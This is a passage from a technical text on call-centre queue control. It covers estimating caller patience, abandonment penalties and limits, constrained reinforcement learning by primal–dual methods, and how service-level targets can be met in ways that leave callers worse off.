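An economist might object to a penalty equal to the full value of prompt service when a customer gives up, arguing that the customer would have waited if the service had been worth much to them.

Mandelbaum and Shimkin's model supports this for callers with the same waiting costs and expectations, since those who value service less leave sooner. But when a caller leaves depends on c and r only through their ratio. A caller who values an answer at 50 and has a waiting cost of 5 per minute, perhaps because they are in pain or have a small child to look after, also leaves after 7.2 minutes. That caller loses five times as much by going unanswered.

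The value inferred from when a caller hangs up also depends on what the caller expects. If a caller with r = 10 and c = 1 believes that the centre forgets 30% of callers, when it really forgets 10%, they will hang up after about 4.5 minutes. An analyst who assumed that the caller knew the true figure would estimate r at about 4. Mandelbaum and Shimkin themselves doubt that customers learn the odds of very long waits accurately, because they rarely experience such waits.

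### Estimating waiting costs from call records

In structural estimation, economists fit a model of how people decide in order to recover their preferences from the choices they made. *Structural estimation of callers' delay sensitivity in call centers* (Akşin, Ata and colleagues, 2013) applies this method to individual calls to an Israeli call centre. In the model, callers decide after each period of waiting whether to continue or hang up, given their reward from service and their cost of waiting, both of which can vary between callers. Any values of the reward and cost imply a probability of hanging up in each period, and Akşin and colleagues estimate the values that best explain the recorded calls.

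They then used the fitted model to predict what would happen if the centre changed the order in which it served callers. They concluded that a model with a fixed patience distribution can be misleading when a centre makes such a major change, because callers respond to the new waits. *Adaptive behavior of impatient customers in tele-queues* (2002) also presents evidence that customers adapt their patience to the wait they expect. This is a problem for most simulators used to train controllers, and for the running example, because they keep θ the same under every policy.

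In Mandelbaum and Shimkin's model, the designer can estimate only the ratio c/r from hang-ups, and needs c or r from another source to set a price in money. Valuing time at $24 an hour, the average retail wage that Ata and Kaşıkaralar started from, makes c 40 cents a minute. If c/r is 0.1, an answer is worth $4. The same method would give $2 for an equally patient caller who earned half as much, even if their problem was just as serious.

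### Patience that the records cut short

Statisticians call the patience of answered callers censored, because the records show only that it was longer than the wait. Leaving these callers out makes the estimate of patience far too low.

Suppose 1,000 class-A callers join a queue, and the centre answers everyone still waiting after 2 minutes. Mean patience is 10 minutes, so about 181 callers hang up first, after an average of 0.97 minutes. Estimating mean patience from those callers alone gives 0.97 minutes, about a tenth of the true figure. Including the answered callers, with a patience of exactly 2 minutes each, raises the estimate to only 1.8 minutes.

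If patience is exponentially distributed, the standard correction estimates mean patience by dividing the total time all callers waited by the number who hung up. The 819 answered callers waited 1,638 minutes and the 181 who hung up waited about 175, so the estimate is 1,813/181, or about 10 minutes.

The error can also change the order of service. If class-B callers had the same 2-minute wait, those who hung up would have waited 0.69 minutes on average, although B's mean patience is 1 minute. The tenfold difference in patience between the classes would then appear to be about 40%. With no penalty, the index would be 0.97 for class A and 1.37 for class B, so the controller would wrongly serve class B first.

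When patience is not exponential, the usual way to estimate it is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which works through the wait in stages. Suppose ten callers join. Two hang up in the first minute, and the centre answers four at the end of it. Of the four who remain, two hang up in the second minute. An estimated 80% of callers would wait more than a minute, and half of those would wait more than two, so the estimate for two minutes is 40%. Leaving out the four answered callers would give 2 in 6, or 33%, while assuming that all four would have waited more than two minutes would give 60%.

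Both corrections assume that the length of the wait offered to a caller is unrelated to their patience. A controller that answers callers who seem about to leave breaks this assumption, because their short patience never appears in the data. Later estimates would overstate callers' patience. The records also contain nothing about waits longer than the longest anyone experienced. If the centre always answers within 2 minutes, any estimate of what callers would do in the third minute comes from the assumed shape of the patience distribution.

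### Patients who leave emergency departments

Hospital records let researchers follow people after they give up waiting. *Factors Associated with Patients Leaving Without Being Seen* (Odorizzi, Blais-Amyot and colleagues, 2025) reports 15,473 such departures in 170,536 emergency visits in Ottawa over two years, or 9.1%.

McNaughton, Austin and colleagues (2024), in *Turbulence in the system*, studied adults in Ontario who left an emergency department without being seen. Of the roughly 131,000 who left in the year to March 2023, 3.4% died or were admitted to hospital within seven days, compared with 2.9% between 2014 and 2020. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, the risk was 14% higher than in the earlier period. The risk of death alone was 46% higher, though deaths were rare, at 110 in the year. Triage nurses had classed 12.9% of the recent patients as emergent, the second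 most urgent of five levels, up from 9.2%.

Many of these patients still sought treatment. About 21% returned to an emergency department within a week, and 39% had an outpatient appointment. Healio's *Many who leave emergency rooms without been seen return within a week* (2025) reports a separate study in which about one in five also returned within a week, usually at around the same time of day.

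The characteristics of patients who leave give some support to the economist's objection. Mataloni, Colais and colleagues (2018), in *Patients who leave Emergency Department without being seen or during treatment*, describe them as generally young and male, with less urgent conditions and longer waits. But *Beyond Wait Times* cites research in which the odds of leaving fell with every additional $10,000 of household income. A patient who will lose a shift's pay may leave sooner than a richer one with the same illness.

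Nihira, Ihara and colleagues (2024) stress in *Factors Associated With Leaving-Without-Being-Seen in Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* that children cannot seek care by themselves, so an early departure may reflect a parent's patience more than the child's need. For *Reasons and Features of Patients Who Leave the Emergency Department*, Abuguyan, Alhusainy and colleagues (2025) telephoned patients within a week of their leaving a hospital in Riyadh to ask why they had gone.

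None of this measures how much harm leaving does, because McNaughton and colleagues compared people who left in one period with people who left in another, not with similar patients who stayed. They cite earlier Canadian research that linked longer waits to more deaths and hospital admissions but found no additional risk from leaving. If that still holds, leaving a crowded department is no worse on average than staying in it, but prompt care would be better than either. Here too, the price of leaving could be close to zero when measured against staying, even if it is large when measured against prompt service.

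An average can also hide a few very large losses. *A Study of "Left Before Treatment Complete" Emergency Department Patients* (Ahmed, Aram and Tutun, 2022) describes a 25-year-old with chest pain who left a Wisconsin emergency department after waiting more than two hours and died the same day. Suppose prompt care is worth 1,000 to the 3.4% of patients who die or enter hospital within a week, and 10 to everyone else. The average loss is then about 44. A designer who set the abandonment penalty at 10, the loss of a typical patient, would leave out more than three-quarters of the harm.

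A nurse has usually assessed patients before they leave, so a hospital does not have to infer their need from their patience. It can set a higher penalty for losing patients in the more urgent triage categories. In Ontario, however, about 5% of the patients who left in the recent period did so before triage, and the designer would still have to guess their need.

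## A limit on the abandonment rate

All the prices so far need a figure for what a lost caller costs. A designer who cannot defend any such figure can instead set a limit, such as allowing at most 20% of callers to hang up, and have the controller keep waiting as low as it can within that limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) argues for this approach because choosing weights for competing goals can be as hard as the learning problem itself, while stating the requirements is often much simpler.

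### From a ratio to a price

A problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the controller optimises one long-run quantity while keeping others within limits. Let C be the average holding cost per minute, L the average number of callers who hang up per minute, and N the average number who arrive per minute. The controller must

minimise C subject to L/N ≤ α.

A learning algorithm collects its score step by step, and a ratio of two long-run totals doesn't break up into steps. Multiplying both sides by N solves this:

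L − αN ≤ 0.

With α at 20%, the centre can keep a counter that goes up by 1 when a caller hangs up and down by 0.2 when one arrives. The limit holds if the counter does not keep growing in the long run.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the limit into the objective with a multiplier η, which cannot be negative. The result is the Lagrangian,

C + η(L − αN).

If the controller cannot influence arrivals, the term ηαN is the same under every policy and drops out of the comparison. What remains is C + ηL, the objective with a fixed penalty, with η where p used to be. In overload the priority index is therefore

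μ(h/θ + η).

This differs from a fixed penalty only in how the price of abandonment is set. Here the designer chooses the acceptable abandonment rate and this limit determines η, whereas with a fixed penalty the designer chooses p and accepts the resulting rate. At the optimum, η is the shadow price of the limit, the increase in holding cost for each further abandonment the designer rules out.

### The running example at 20%

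In the running example, 16 callers arrive each minute, so the limit allows 3.2 to hang up. Serving class A first breaks the limit, while serving class B first meets it but causes more waiting than necessary. The solution that meets the limit with the least waiting puts 60% weight on serving class A first and 40% on serving class B first.

| | Class A first | Optimum at 20% | Class B first |
|---|---|---|---|
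| Average servers on A and on B | 8 and 2 | 7.2 and 2.8 | 6 and 4 |
| A callers lost per minute | 0 | 0.8 (10%) | 2 (25%) |
| B callers lost per minute | 4 (50%) | 2.4 (30%) | 0 |
| Share of all callers lost | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Holding cost per minute | 4 | 10.4 | 20 |

Switching fully from one order to the other prevents 2 hang-ups a minute and adds 16 to the holding cost, or 8 for each hang-up prevented. This is the shadow price for any limit between 12.5% and 25%, and it equals the break-even penalty found earlier. For example, tightening the limit from 20% to 19% prevents another 0.16 hang-ups a minute and adds 1.28 to the holding cost.

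No fixed penalty reliably leads to a 20% abandonment rate. With a penalty below 8, the centre loses 25% of its callers, and with one above 8 it loses 12.5%. At exactly 8, every split between these extremes is equally good, so the penalty does not favour the one that loses 20%.

To reach 20%, the controller has to mix the two orders. It could choose between them at random, with suitable probabilities, whenever a server becomes free, or alternate between them through the day. In the fluid calculation the method makes no difference, as long as all ten servers stay busy and class A gets 7.2 of them on average. In a real centre the queues fluctuate, so a rule can also depend on their length, for example by taking a B caller whenever more than three are waiting. A fixed penalty could then produce more than two loss rates, with smaller gaps between them, but a limit can still fall in a gap.

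### Why a price may not reproduce a limit

Policies have to be mixed because of the form of the Lagrangian. If a controller follows one policy 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, its average score is 60% of the first policy's score plus 40% of the second's. A mixture can therefore never score higher than the better policy, and it matches that policy only when the two score equally.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From a site it can stay or return to base, but from the base it must move to one of the sites. The agent can solve the problem by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two available moves, which leads it to spend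 a third of its time in each place.

A designer could instead replace the two requirements with rewards for time at the sites, and give time at the base a reward of 1. If both site rewards are below 1, the agent returns to base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the sites. If one site's reward is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays at that site forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the rewards don't favor the correct one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that some constrained problems have no equivalent with fixed weights. The queue has the same problem at a penalty of 8.

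This may seem to contradict the title of the paper by Paternain and colleagues. The duality gap is the difference between the best value of the constrained problem and the value obtained from the Lagrangian with the best possible multiplier. In the running example, the lowest value the controller can reach for a given η is

- 4 + 0.8η when η is below 8, with class A first;
- 20 − 1.2η when η is above 8, with class B first.

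The highest of these values over all η is 10.4, at η = 8. This equals the cost of the constrained optimum, so the gap is zero, as the theorem implies. The multiplier gives the right cost and price, but it doesn't single out the policy that achieves that cost.

Paternain and colleagues prove their result for discounted rewards under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly within every limit. Their proof uses the fact that, for any weighted average of two policies' visit frequencies, a third policy visits each combination of state and action that often. Loosening a limit therefore brings diminishing returns, which is enough to make the duality gap zero.

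A call centre has no natural discount, so long-run averages matter more here. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove that the gap is also zero for long-run averages when the numbers of states and actions are finite and at least one policy satisfies the limit. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs allows systems in which a single policy can settle into different long-run patterns, depending on the starting state or on chance. The older results already cover the call centre if its waiting room has a maximum size, because the centre can then empty by chance under any policy.

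Replacing an average limit with a discounted one can let long-run abandonment exceed the limit. Suppose the controller discounts by 0.99 per second, and the centre starts with all ten servers busy and nobody waiting. Class B's queue takes a few minutes to build up, and discounting gives those minutes most of the weight. Serving class A first then has a discounted loss of about 16%, which meets a 20% limit even though the centre loses 25% of callers in the long run. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, also warn that a bound on discounted cost may not enforce the same bound on the long-run average.

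The guarantee can also fail if the limit must hold under the worst of several plausible models, perhaps because nobody knows how patient callers are. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the duality gap is positive when a transition probability is uncertain and zero when it is known.

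### Who is lost within the limit

A limit on the total abandonment rate leaves the controller free to choose which callers to lose, and it chooses those whose loss costs least. In the running example, it could lose as few as 2 callers a minute, but it loses the full 3.2 that the limit allows because this reduces the cost of waiting.

Suppose that half of the B callers have a mean patience of 30 seconds instead of a minute, but their calls take just as long. Each loss from this group adds only half a minute of waiting, compared with a minute for other B callers and ten for A callers. Under the best policy that meets the 20% limit, all 2.4 of class B's losses now come from this group. The group loses 60% of its callers, the other B callers all get through, and the centre still reports a loss of 20%.

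If a limit on abandonment doesn't bind, its multiplier is zero and the controller acts as it would without the limit. For example, serving class A first leads to 25% abandonment, which already meets a limit of 30%. A limit of 25% has the same result, so a manager who chose the limit by looking at the centre's recent performance might be approving what the controller was already doing.

A limit of 10% cannot be met, because it allows 1.6 hang-ups a minute and every policy loses at least 2. An algorithm that raises the multiplier whenever the limit is broken will therefore raise it forever. In the running example this doesn't change the order of service once η has passed 8, but in a more detailed model waiting gradually loses all influence on the policy, as it does with a very large fixed penalty. To prevent this, many algorithms cap the multiplier, and they calculate the cap from the margin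 by which some policy stays under the limit. With a 20% limit, serving class B first stays under it by 1.2 hang-ups a minute, which is enough to show that the shadow price cannot exceed 8. With a 10% limit there is no margin, so the cap cannot be calculated, and the remedy is to add staff or loosen the limit.

#### Averages over a day

The period over which the centre measures abandonment also matters. Suppose the running example describes two busy hours in a ten-hour day, and callers of each class arrive at half that rate the rest of the time. Ten servers can answer everyone outside the peak. Over the day 5,760 people call, and serving class A first at the peak loses 480 of them, or 8.3%. A daily limit of 20% therefore has a price of zero, even though half of the class-B callers hang up at the peak. To cut the peak loss to 20%, the designer would have to set the daily limit at about 6.7%.

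Separate limits for each half-hour would prevent abandonments from being concentrated at the peak, but rates measured over half-hours vary more by chance than rates measured over longer periods. About 480 people call in half an hour at the peak. If callers abandoned independently, a centre with a true abandonment rate of 20% would record more than 22% in roughly one half-hour in seven. A controller that reacted to every such result would often be responding to noise.

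#### Diluting the ratio

A centre can also meet a limit on a ratio by increasing the denominator. Suppose the centre starts counting 4 contacts a minute that a machine handles, such as requests for an account balance. With class A first, it still loses 4 callers a minute, but out of 20 contacts instead of 16. The loss rate falls from 25% to 20%, so the centre complies and the multiplier drops to zero, although callers are no better off.

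A controller that can influence arrivals has a direct incentive to attract easy contacts. The term ηαN no longer drops out, because N now depends on the controller's actions, and each additional contact earns a credit of ηα. At a multiplier of 8 the credit is 1.6, so attracting five easy contacts gains as much as preventing one hang-up.

Repeat calls distort the ratio in the opposite direction. In the earlier example where 80% of B callers redial after hanging up, serving class A first gives a loss rate of 62.5% if the centre counts calls, but 25% if it counts customers. A designer therefore has to decide whether the limit applies to calls or customers, and has to exclude automated contacts from the count.

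### A limit for each class

Separate limits stop the controller from concentrating the losses in one class. Suppose that each class may lose at most 20% of its callers, or 1.6 a minute. Two servers' worth of work must stay undone. If a and b are the numbers of A and B callers lost per minute, then with all servers busy

a + b/2 = 2.

Losing class B callers is cheaper, so the controller uses all of class B's allowance. With b = 1.6, a is 1.2. Class A loses 15% of its callers and class B loses 20%, and the holding cost rises from 10.4 to 13.6 a minute. The total loss is 17.5%, below what the overall limit required.

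Each limit now has its own shadow price. Class A's limit is slack, so its shadow price is zero. Preventing one more class B abandonment takes half a minute of a server's time away from class A. This adds 5 in waiting for class A and saves 1 for class B, so the shadow price of class B's limit is 4. With these prices, the index is 10 for class A and 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 for class B. Because the indices are tied, this solution also requires mixing, with 60% weight on serving class B first.

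If both classes lose the same share x, the equation becomes 8x + 4x = 2, so x is 16.7%. The staff cannot meet a lower limit for both classes, although the centre as a whole can reduce its losses to 12.5%. A designer who applied an achievable overall limit of 15% to each class would therefore be setting limits the staff could not meet.

The limits can differ between the classes. First come, first served loses about 5% of class A and 40% of class B. If the designer sets those figures as the limits, then in the fluid calculation the only division of the servers that satisfies both is the one first come, first served would produce. The controller then cannot lose a larger share of either class than first come, first served does, but it also cannot improve on that baseline, so a designer might want to set the limits slightly higher.

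Per-class limits protect only the groups that the designer has defined. In the version with two kinds of B caller, a 20% limit on class B as a whole could be met even if all 1.6 of its losses came from the less patient half, 40% of whom would then hang up. A separate limit for that half would prevent this, but it would add another multiplier to learn and another group whose losses the centre has to measure.

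### Learning the price by trial and error

A designer who knew all the rates could solve the problem directly. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, formulate it as a linear programme, which standard software can solve quickly. The unknowns are the shares of time that the system spends in each state taking each action. These shares must add up to 1, the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it, and the limit on abandonment is one more linear condition. Dividing the share for a state and action by the total for that state gives the probability of choosing that action there. The policy randomises in any state where this probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

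When the rates are unknown, the most common approach is primal–dual learning, which adjusts the policy and the multiplier in turn:

1. Start with a multiplier, often zero.
2. Train the controller with the current multiplier as the penalty for each hang-up.
3. Run it for a while, and count hang-ups and arrivals.
4. Raise the multiplier in proportion to the number of hang-ups above the limit, or lower it in proportion to the number below, but never let it fall under zero.
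5. Return to step 2.

Suppose that in the running example each round lasts an hour, the step size is 0.5, and the controller immediately finds the best policy for each multiplier. At first η is zero and class A goes first. The centre loses 0.8 callers a minute more than the limit allows, so η rises by 0.4 each round and reaches 8 after 20 rounds. If class A goes first in that tie, η rises to 8.4. Then class B goes first, the centre loses 1.2 fewer callers a minute than the limit allows, and η falls to 7.8.

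From there the multiplier moves through 8.2 and 7.6 and back to 8, and the cycle repeats. In every five rounds, class A goes first three times and class B twice, which is the 60:40 mixture that the limit requires. The centre does not lose exactly 20% in any single round, and the learning never settles on one policy, but the switching produces the right average.

The first 20 rounds all break the limit, producing 960 more hang-ups than it permits, and the later rounds never offset this excess. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the multiplier keeps a record of past shortfalls. As long as the multiplier hasn't hit zero, the accumulated excess equals the multiplier divided by the step size. The excess therefore stays bounded while the number of callers grows, and the average abandonment rate approaches 20%. A larger step would shorten the initial period but widen the later swings.

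Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the multiplier keeps adjusting while the controller works, the long-run averages meet every limit with probability one, and the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The guarantee does not cover any single policy along the way, so it no longer applies if an operator stops the adjustment and keeps the current policy.

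#### What happens when training stops

Most designers want to stop training and install one policy. In the running example, that policy would lose either 25% or 12.5% of callers, depending on the round in which training ended. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, show the same oscillation in a problem with only two actions. They note that the usual guarantees for primal–dual methods apply to a mixture of all the policies produced during training. Using the mixture means storing every policy and drawing one at random, and the limit then holds only on average over the draw.

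If the centre draws once and keeps the result, it has a 60% chance of losing a quarter of its callers from then on. If it draws again each morning, it loses 20% of them in the long run, but it still exceeds the limit on three days in five.

Researchers count such violations in two ways. Soft violation lets good days cancel out bad ones, while hard violation counts only the excess on bad days. With a new draw each morning and eight-hour days, an A-first day has 384 more hang-ups than the limit allows. Over 100 days, the soft violation is about zero and the hard violation is about 23,000 callers. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of training episodes even when soft violation is zero, and that its own guarantees do not make each episode safe. A later good day does not compensate a caller who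 hung up on a bad one, but a manager with a yearly target may reasonably care only about soft violation.

Training is slower in practice than in the calculation above, because a primal–dual method usually changes the policy only a little each time it adjusts the multiplier. In the experiment by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues with the base and two sites, it took about 382,000 rounds for the multiplier to pass the point at which the agent should have switched, but the agent didn't switch until about round 390,000. The multiplier kept rising in between, which made the temporary violations larger.

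Three methods avoid depending on the last round of an oscillating process. In one, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a controller across all values of the multiplier, which it observes as part of its state. The multiplier then keeps adjusting during normal operation. A call centre using this method would switch to serving class B first after a run of excessive losses, and switch back once the excess had shrunk.

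Lu and colleagues instead give the controller a small bonus for keeping its choices random. The best policy for each multiplier is then unique, and near the tie it divides its choices between the classes instead of jumping from one to the other. Their method produces a single final policy that comes within a chosen error of both the best reward and the limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes about 11 times as many policy updates, versus 4 times for a more cumbersome version that nearly solves the problem for each multiplier. The final policy may exceed the limit by up to the chosen error, so a designer who needs at most 20% should aim slightly lower. The proof covers discounted problems, not long-run averages.

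Yu, Bae and Lee put the running total of violations into the state. In a call centre this would be the counter of hang-ups and arrivals introduced above. A hang-up carries no penalty while the counter is below zero. Above zero, the penalty grows with the counter up to a cap. If the cap were 16, the penalty would be 8 when the counter was halfway to the point where the cap applies, and the counter should hover around that halfway point. The rule linking the counter to the penalty is fixed, so the controller doesn't have to relearn the value of each state whenever a multiplier changes. The rule for updating the counter is also known in advance, so the controller has to learn only how the queue behaves.

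### Guarantees and experiments for long-run averages

Theorists measure this kind of learning by two running totals. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy that stays within the limit, and violation is the accumulated excess over the limit. If both grow more slowly than the number of decisions T, the average regret and violation per decision approach zero.

For long-run averages, the primal–dual method in Aggarwal and colleagues' monograph keeps both totals to the order of T^(4/5) and can use policies such as neural networks. Yu, Baek and Lee's May 2026 algorithm reaches T^(2/3) in problems with a particular linear structure. The counter method of September 2026 reaches √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors, in problems small enough to list every state. For T = 1,000,000 decisions, these expressions come to about 63,000, 10,000 and 1,000. They rest on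 different assumptions and leave out constants that can be large, so they indicate how fast errors shrink but do not predict the number of excess hang-ups.

Aggarwal and colleagues also describe algorithms that estimate how the system behaves and then solve the linear programme. They use a slightly stricter limit and relax it as the estimates improve. Regret then grows with the square root of time, and the total violation is zero. The system can still exceed the limit early in training, provided that it later stays far enough below the limit to compensate.

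The algorithms were tested on a queue with one server and room for five customers. At each step the controller chose a probability of completing a service, from 20% to 80%, and a probability that a customer would arrive, from 40% to 70%. The reward was higher when the queue was shorter. One limit capped the average service effort, and the other kept arrivals from falling too low. Without limits, the best average reward was 4.8, and the reported constraint values show that the optimal policy always chose the highest service probability and the lowest arrival probability. With both limits, the best reward was 4.48. The limit on arrivals matters for the same reason as a limit on abandonment. Without it, a controller can shorten the queue by serving fewer people.

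The experiment used a queue that customers could not abandon. Over 500,000 steps and 50 runs, the algorithm that sampled plausible models of the queue came close to the best reward quickly. A more cautious algorithm, which planned with optimistic estimates, did poorly until it had collected enough data. A third, which updated a multiplier from the violations it observed, approached the optimum and then began to oscillate.

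Another experiment shows how a designer can find the multiplier by hand. Raeis, Tizghadam and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *Queue-Learning*, trained a controller to set the speeds of three service stages in a row, with a limit on how many jobs could finish late. They tried multipliers of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. Lower values broke the limit, about 14 just met it, and higher values used more capacity than necessary. Even after training, the share of late jobs varied from one short period to the next, and it varied more when the controller adjusted the speeds less often. The same search for a multiplier could fail in the running example, where no multiplier reliably gives 20%.

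Primal–dual methods can also treat the number of servers as the limit. In *Lagrange Index Policy for Restless Bandits with Average Reward*, Avrachenkov, Borkar and Shah (2024) study problems in which a controller can attend to only a fixed number of changing tasks at once. They require that number to hold only on average and learn a single multiplier for it, which is the price of attending to a task. Each task's index is the gain from attending to it at that price. In the running example with the 20% limit, the corresponding price is 18 per minute of a server's time, which is the index that both classes share.

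Their algorithm updates its estimates of these gains quickly and the multiplier slowly, so the estimates have nearly settled each time the multiplier changes. Avrachenkov and colleagues prove that both converge when the algorithm stores a value for every state and action. They have no such proof for the neural-network version, but report that it works well in practice. One variant never exceeds the real number of servers, even in training. It acts on the ranking, but updates the multiplier using the choices it would have made without the hard limit. An abandonment limit cannot be enforced this way, because the controller only chooses whom to serve, and customers hang up after it has made that choice.

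*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) applies the method to a system closer to a call centre, with several classes of customer and several pools of servers who cannot interrupt a service once it has begun. Its costs are for waiting and for sending customers to particular pools, and the objective is discounted. No experiment found up to October 2026 trains a queue controller under a limit on abandonment and reports which customers hang up, so the evidence on how such a limit distributes abandonment among customers comes from theory and from calculations like those above.

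## Waiting-time targets that give late customers no value

Many call centres set a target for the service level, the share of callers whom staff answer within a stated time, rather than limiting abandonment directly. CCW Digital's *Service Level* calls 80% within 20 seconds a common target, though not an industry standard. Contracts with outside call centres often include a service-level target too. *Staffing to Maximize Profit for Call Centers with Alternate Service-Level Agreements* (Baron and Milner, 2009) describes agreements that define an acceptable delay or abandonment rate, sometimes with penalties for missing it.

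A waiting target can substitute for an abandonment limit because waits and hang-ups usually rise together. If patience is exponential with rate θ, the share of callers who hang up equals θ times the average wait of everyone who joined. Zeltyn (2005), in *Abandonment and Customers' Patience in Tele-Queues*, plots this share against average wait for 4,158 hours of calls to an Israeli bank, and estimates from the slope that mean patience was about 446 seconds. A telephone-system manual on ManualsOnline includes keeping abandonment below 5% among the aims of a suitable service level. A waiting target is also easier to act on, since the centre largely controls waiting times but callers decide when to hang up.

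But the formula uses the average wait, while the target depends only on how many waits are shorter than 20 seconds. A controller can therefore raise the service level without reducing the average wait or the number of hang-ups.

### Why the newer caller goes first

Suppose the target is 20 seconds and an agent will be free in 5 seconds. One caller has waited 25 seconds and has already missed the target. A second has waited 10 seconds and will have waited 15 when the agent is free, so only answering the second caller earns credit. Answering the first would also keep the agent busy while the second becomes late.

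If the agent will not be free for 15 seconds, both callers will be late and the controller will get no reward for serving either. About 16 callers a minute arrive in the running example, so the next one should arrive within about 4 seconds. If agents can't interrupt calls, the controller does better by leaving the agent idle until then than by assigning a minute-long call that brings no reward.

The next table uses the fluid calculation to compare two ways of choosing among callers of the same class. It shows the running example with class B served first.

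| | Oldest caller first | Newest caller first |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered per minute | 14 | 14 |
| Callers lost per minute | 2, all class A | 2, all class A |
| Callers waiting | 20 | 20 |
| Wait of A callers who get through | 2.9 minutes | almost none |
| Mean wait of A callers who hang up | 1.4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Share of all callers answered within 20 seconds | 50% | 87.5% |

With the same staff, answering the newest caller first takes the service level from missing its target to meeting it comfortably. Total waiting time stays the same, and so do losses, because exponential patience is memoryless. But a quarter of class-A callers now wait on hold until they give up, with almost no chance of an answer.

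Strict first come, first served across both classes scores worst. Every caller who is answered waits about 31 seconds, so the fluid service level is zero, even though the centre answers more than three-quarters of its callers. Random fluctuations would let a real centre answer some callers in time, but the target would still give it a strong reason to change the order in which it answers calls.

If the controller has to keep waiting low while answering 80% of all callers within 20 seconds, its best policy divides the servers as it did under the 20% abandonment limit, with 7.2 on class A and 2.8 on class B. It answers 12.8 callers a minute, all of them in time, and everyone else eventually hangs up. The multiplier on the target is again 8, so the two requirements are equally strict in this example, but only the abandonment limit lets the controller answer callers in order of arrival.

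A target for the average wait has a different weakness, which is that very different policies can meet it equally well. *What's in a Constraint?* considers a limit on the average speed of answer for a single class of customers. Any policy that keeps servers busy while people wait meets this limit equally well, whether it serves the earliest or the latest arrival first. Requiring the smallest possible variance in waits leaves only first come, first served. With several classes, the limit does not determine how to share the waiting between them, even if each class has its own first-come, first-served queue. One remedy in the paper is to keep the queue lengths in fixed proportions.

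### Which callers the percentage includes

Suppose 100 people phone a call centre. Staff answer 80 within the target time and 15 late, and the other 5 hang up. The service level is 80% if the centre counts everyone, and 84.2% (80 out of 95) if it excludes those who hung up. If the 15 late callers had also hung up, the second figure would be 100% (80 out of 80), although the centre would have helped 15 fewer people.

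Zeltyn calls the share of answered callers who were answered in time "even worse" than the usual measure, which counts all callers. In his example, ten agents receive 300 calls an hour, and both calls and patience last 2 minutes on average. The agents answer 71.1% of callers within 30 seconds and 16.4% later, while 12.5% hang up. A centre that aims to answer 80% within 30 seconds would miss its target if it counted all callers, but would meet it with 81.3% if it counted only those answered.

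Commercial software often leaves this choice to the manager. Cisco's *How to Perform Service Level Calculation for Calltypes* describes three settings for callers who hang up before the time limit. The centre can exclude them, count them as failures or count them as successes. If the five callers above hung up within 20 seconds, the three settings would give service levels of 84.2%, 80% and 85%.

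The effect on a controller is easiest to see with a running counter like the one for the abandonment limit. The counter for an 80% target goes up by 1 for every success and down by 0.8 for every caller included in the percentage. The controller must keep the counter from falling indefinitely.

| What happens to the caller | Hang-ups count as failures | Hang-ups excluded | Hang-ups count as successes |
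|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in time | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Answered late | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Hangs up | −0.8 | 0 | +0.2 |

When hang-ups count as failures, the controller gets the same score whether a late caller is answered or leaves. If staff must answer in order, the departure still helps its score by freeing an agent for callers who could still be answered in time. When the percentage excludes hang-ups, each late caller who hangs up spares the controller a penalty of 0.8, equal to the gain from answering four callers promptly.

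Cisco's exclusion applies only to people who hang up before the limit. Anyone who leaves after 20 seconds remains in the total as a failure, so the 15 late callers could not raise the figure to 100% by giving up later. This removes one incentive, but the controller still gains if callers who would have been answered late hang up early, which a discouraging announcement in the first few seconds would cause. If early hang-ups count as successes, each of these callers raises the counter by a full point.

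A call centre described in a question sent to Call Centre Helper's *Service Level Vs Abandonment Rates* handled about 3,000 calls a day across roughly 30 lines, with a service level of about 95% and 1.5% abandonment. One line had a service level of about 96% but lost up to 15% of its callers. Those two figures add up to more than 100%, so if they cover the same period, the service level must have excluded at least some lost callers or counted them as successes.

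Zeltyn recommends reporting the share of callers answered in time together with the share who hang up. He also offers a finer version with four groups: callers answered in time, callers answered late, callers who hang up within a few seconds, and callers who hang up later. In his example, with a cut-off of 10 seconds, 3.9% of callers hang up early and 8.6% hang up later. He treats the early group as undetermined, since the centre had little chance to answer them. He suggests giving callers who were answered late a higher priority next time.

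Reporting both figures also helps if a controller has to meet a target for each. One of Zeltyn's staffing examples requires at least 80% of callers to get an answer within 20 seconds and allows at most 3% to hang up. Under these targets, a controller could not leave a fifth of its callers on hold until they gave up, but it could still answer them very late, because neither target limits the longest wait.

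### When a threshold makes idling optimal

Some designers apply a threshold to the length of the queue instead of each caller's wait. Atar and colleagues use such a cost, equal to 1 when more than c customers are waiting and 0 otherwise, to show that a sensible-looking objective can reward idle servers. If customers hang up faster than servers can finish with them (θ > μ), a controller does better by leaving some of them waiting than by serving everyone it can.

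The reason is that waiting carries no penalty below the threshold. To avoid crossing the threshold later, the controller should empty the system as fast as possible now, which in this case means leaving customers in the queue.

In the earlier variation with only class-B callers, θ was 1 and μ was 0.5. Suppose ten servers face 8 of these callers a minute, and the cost applies when more than ten callers are waiting. Consider two policies:

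- Servers answer whenever someone is waiting.
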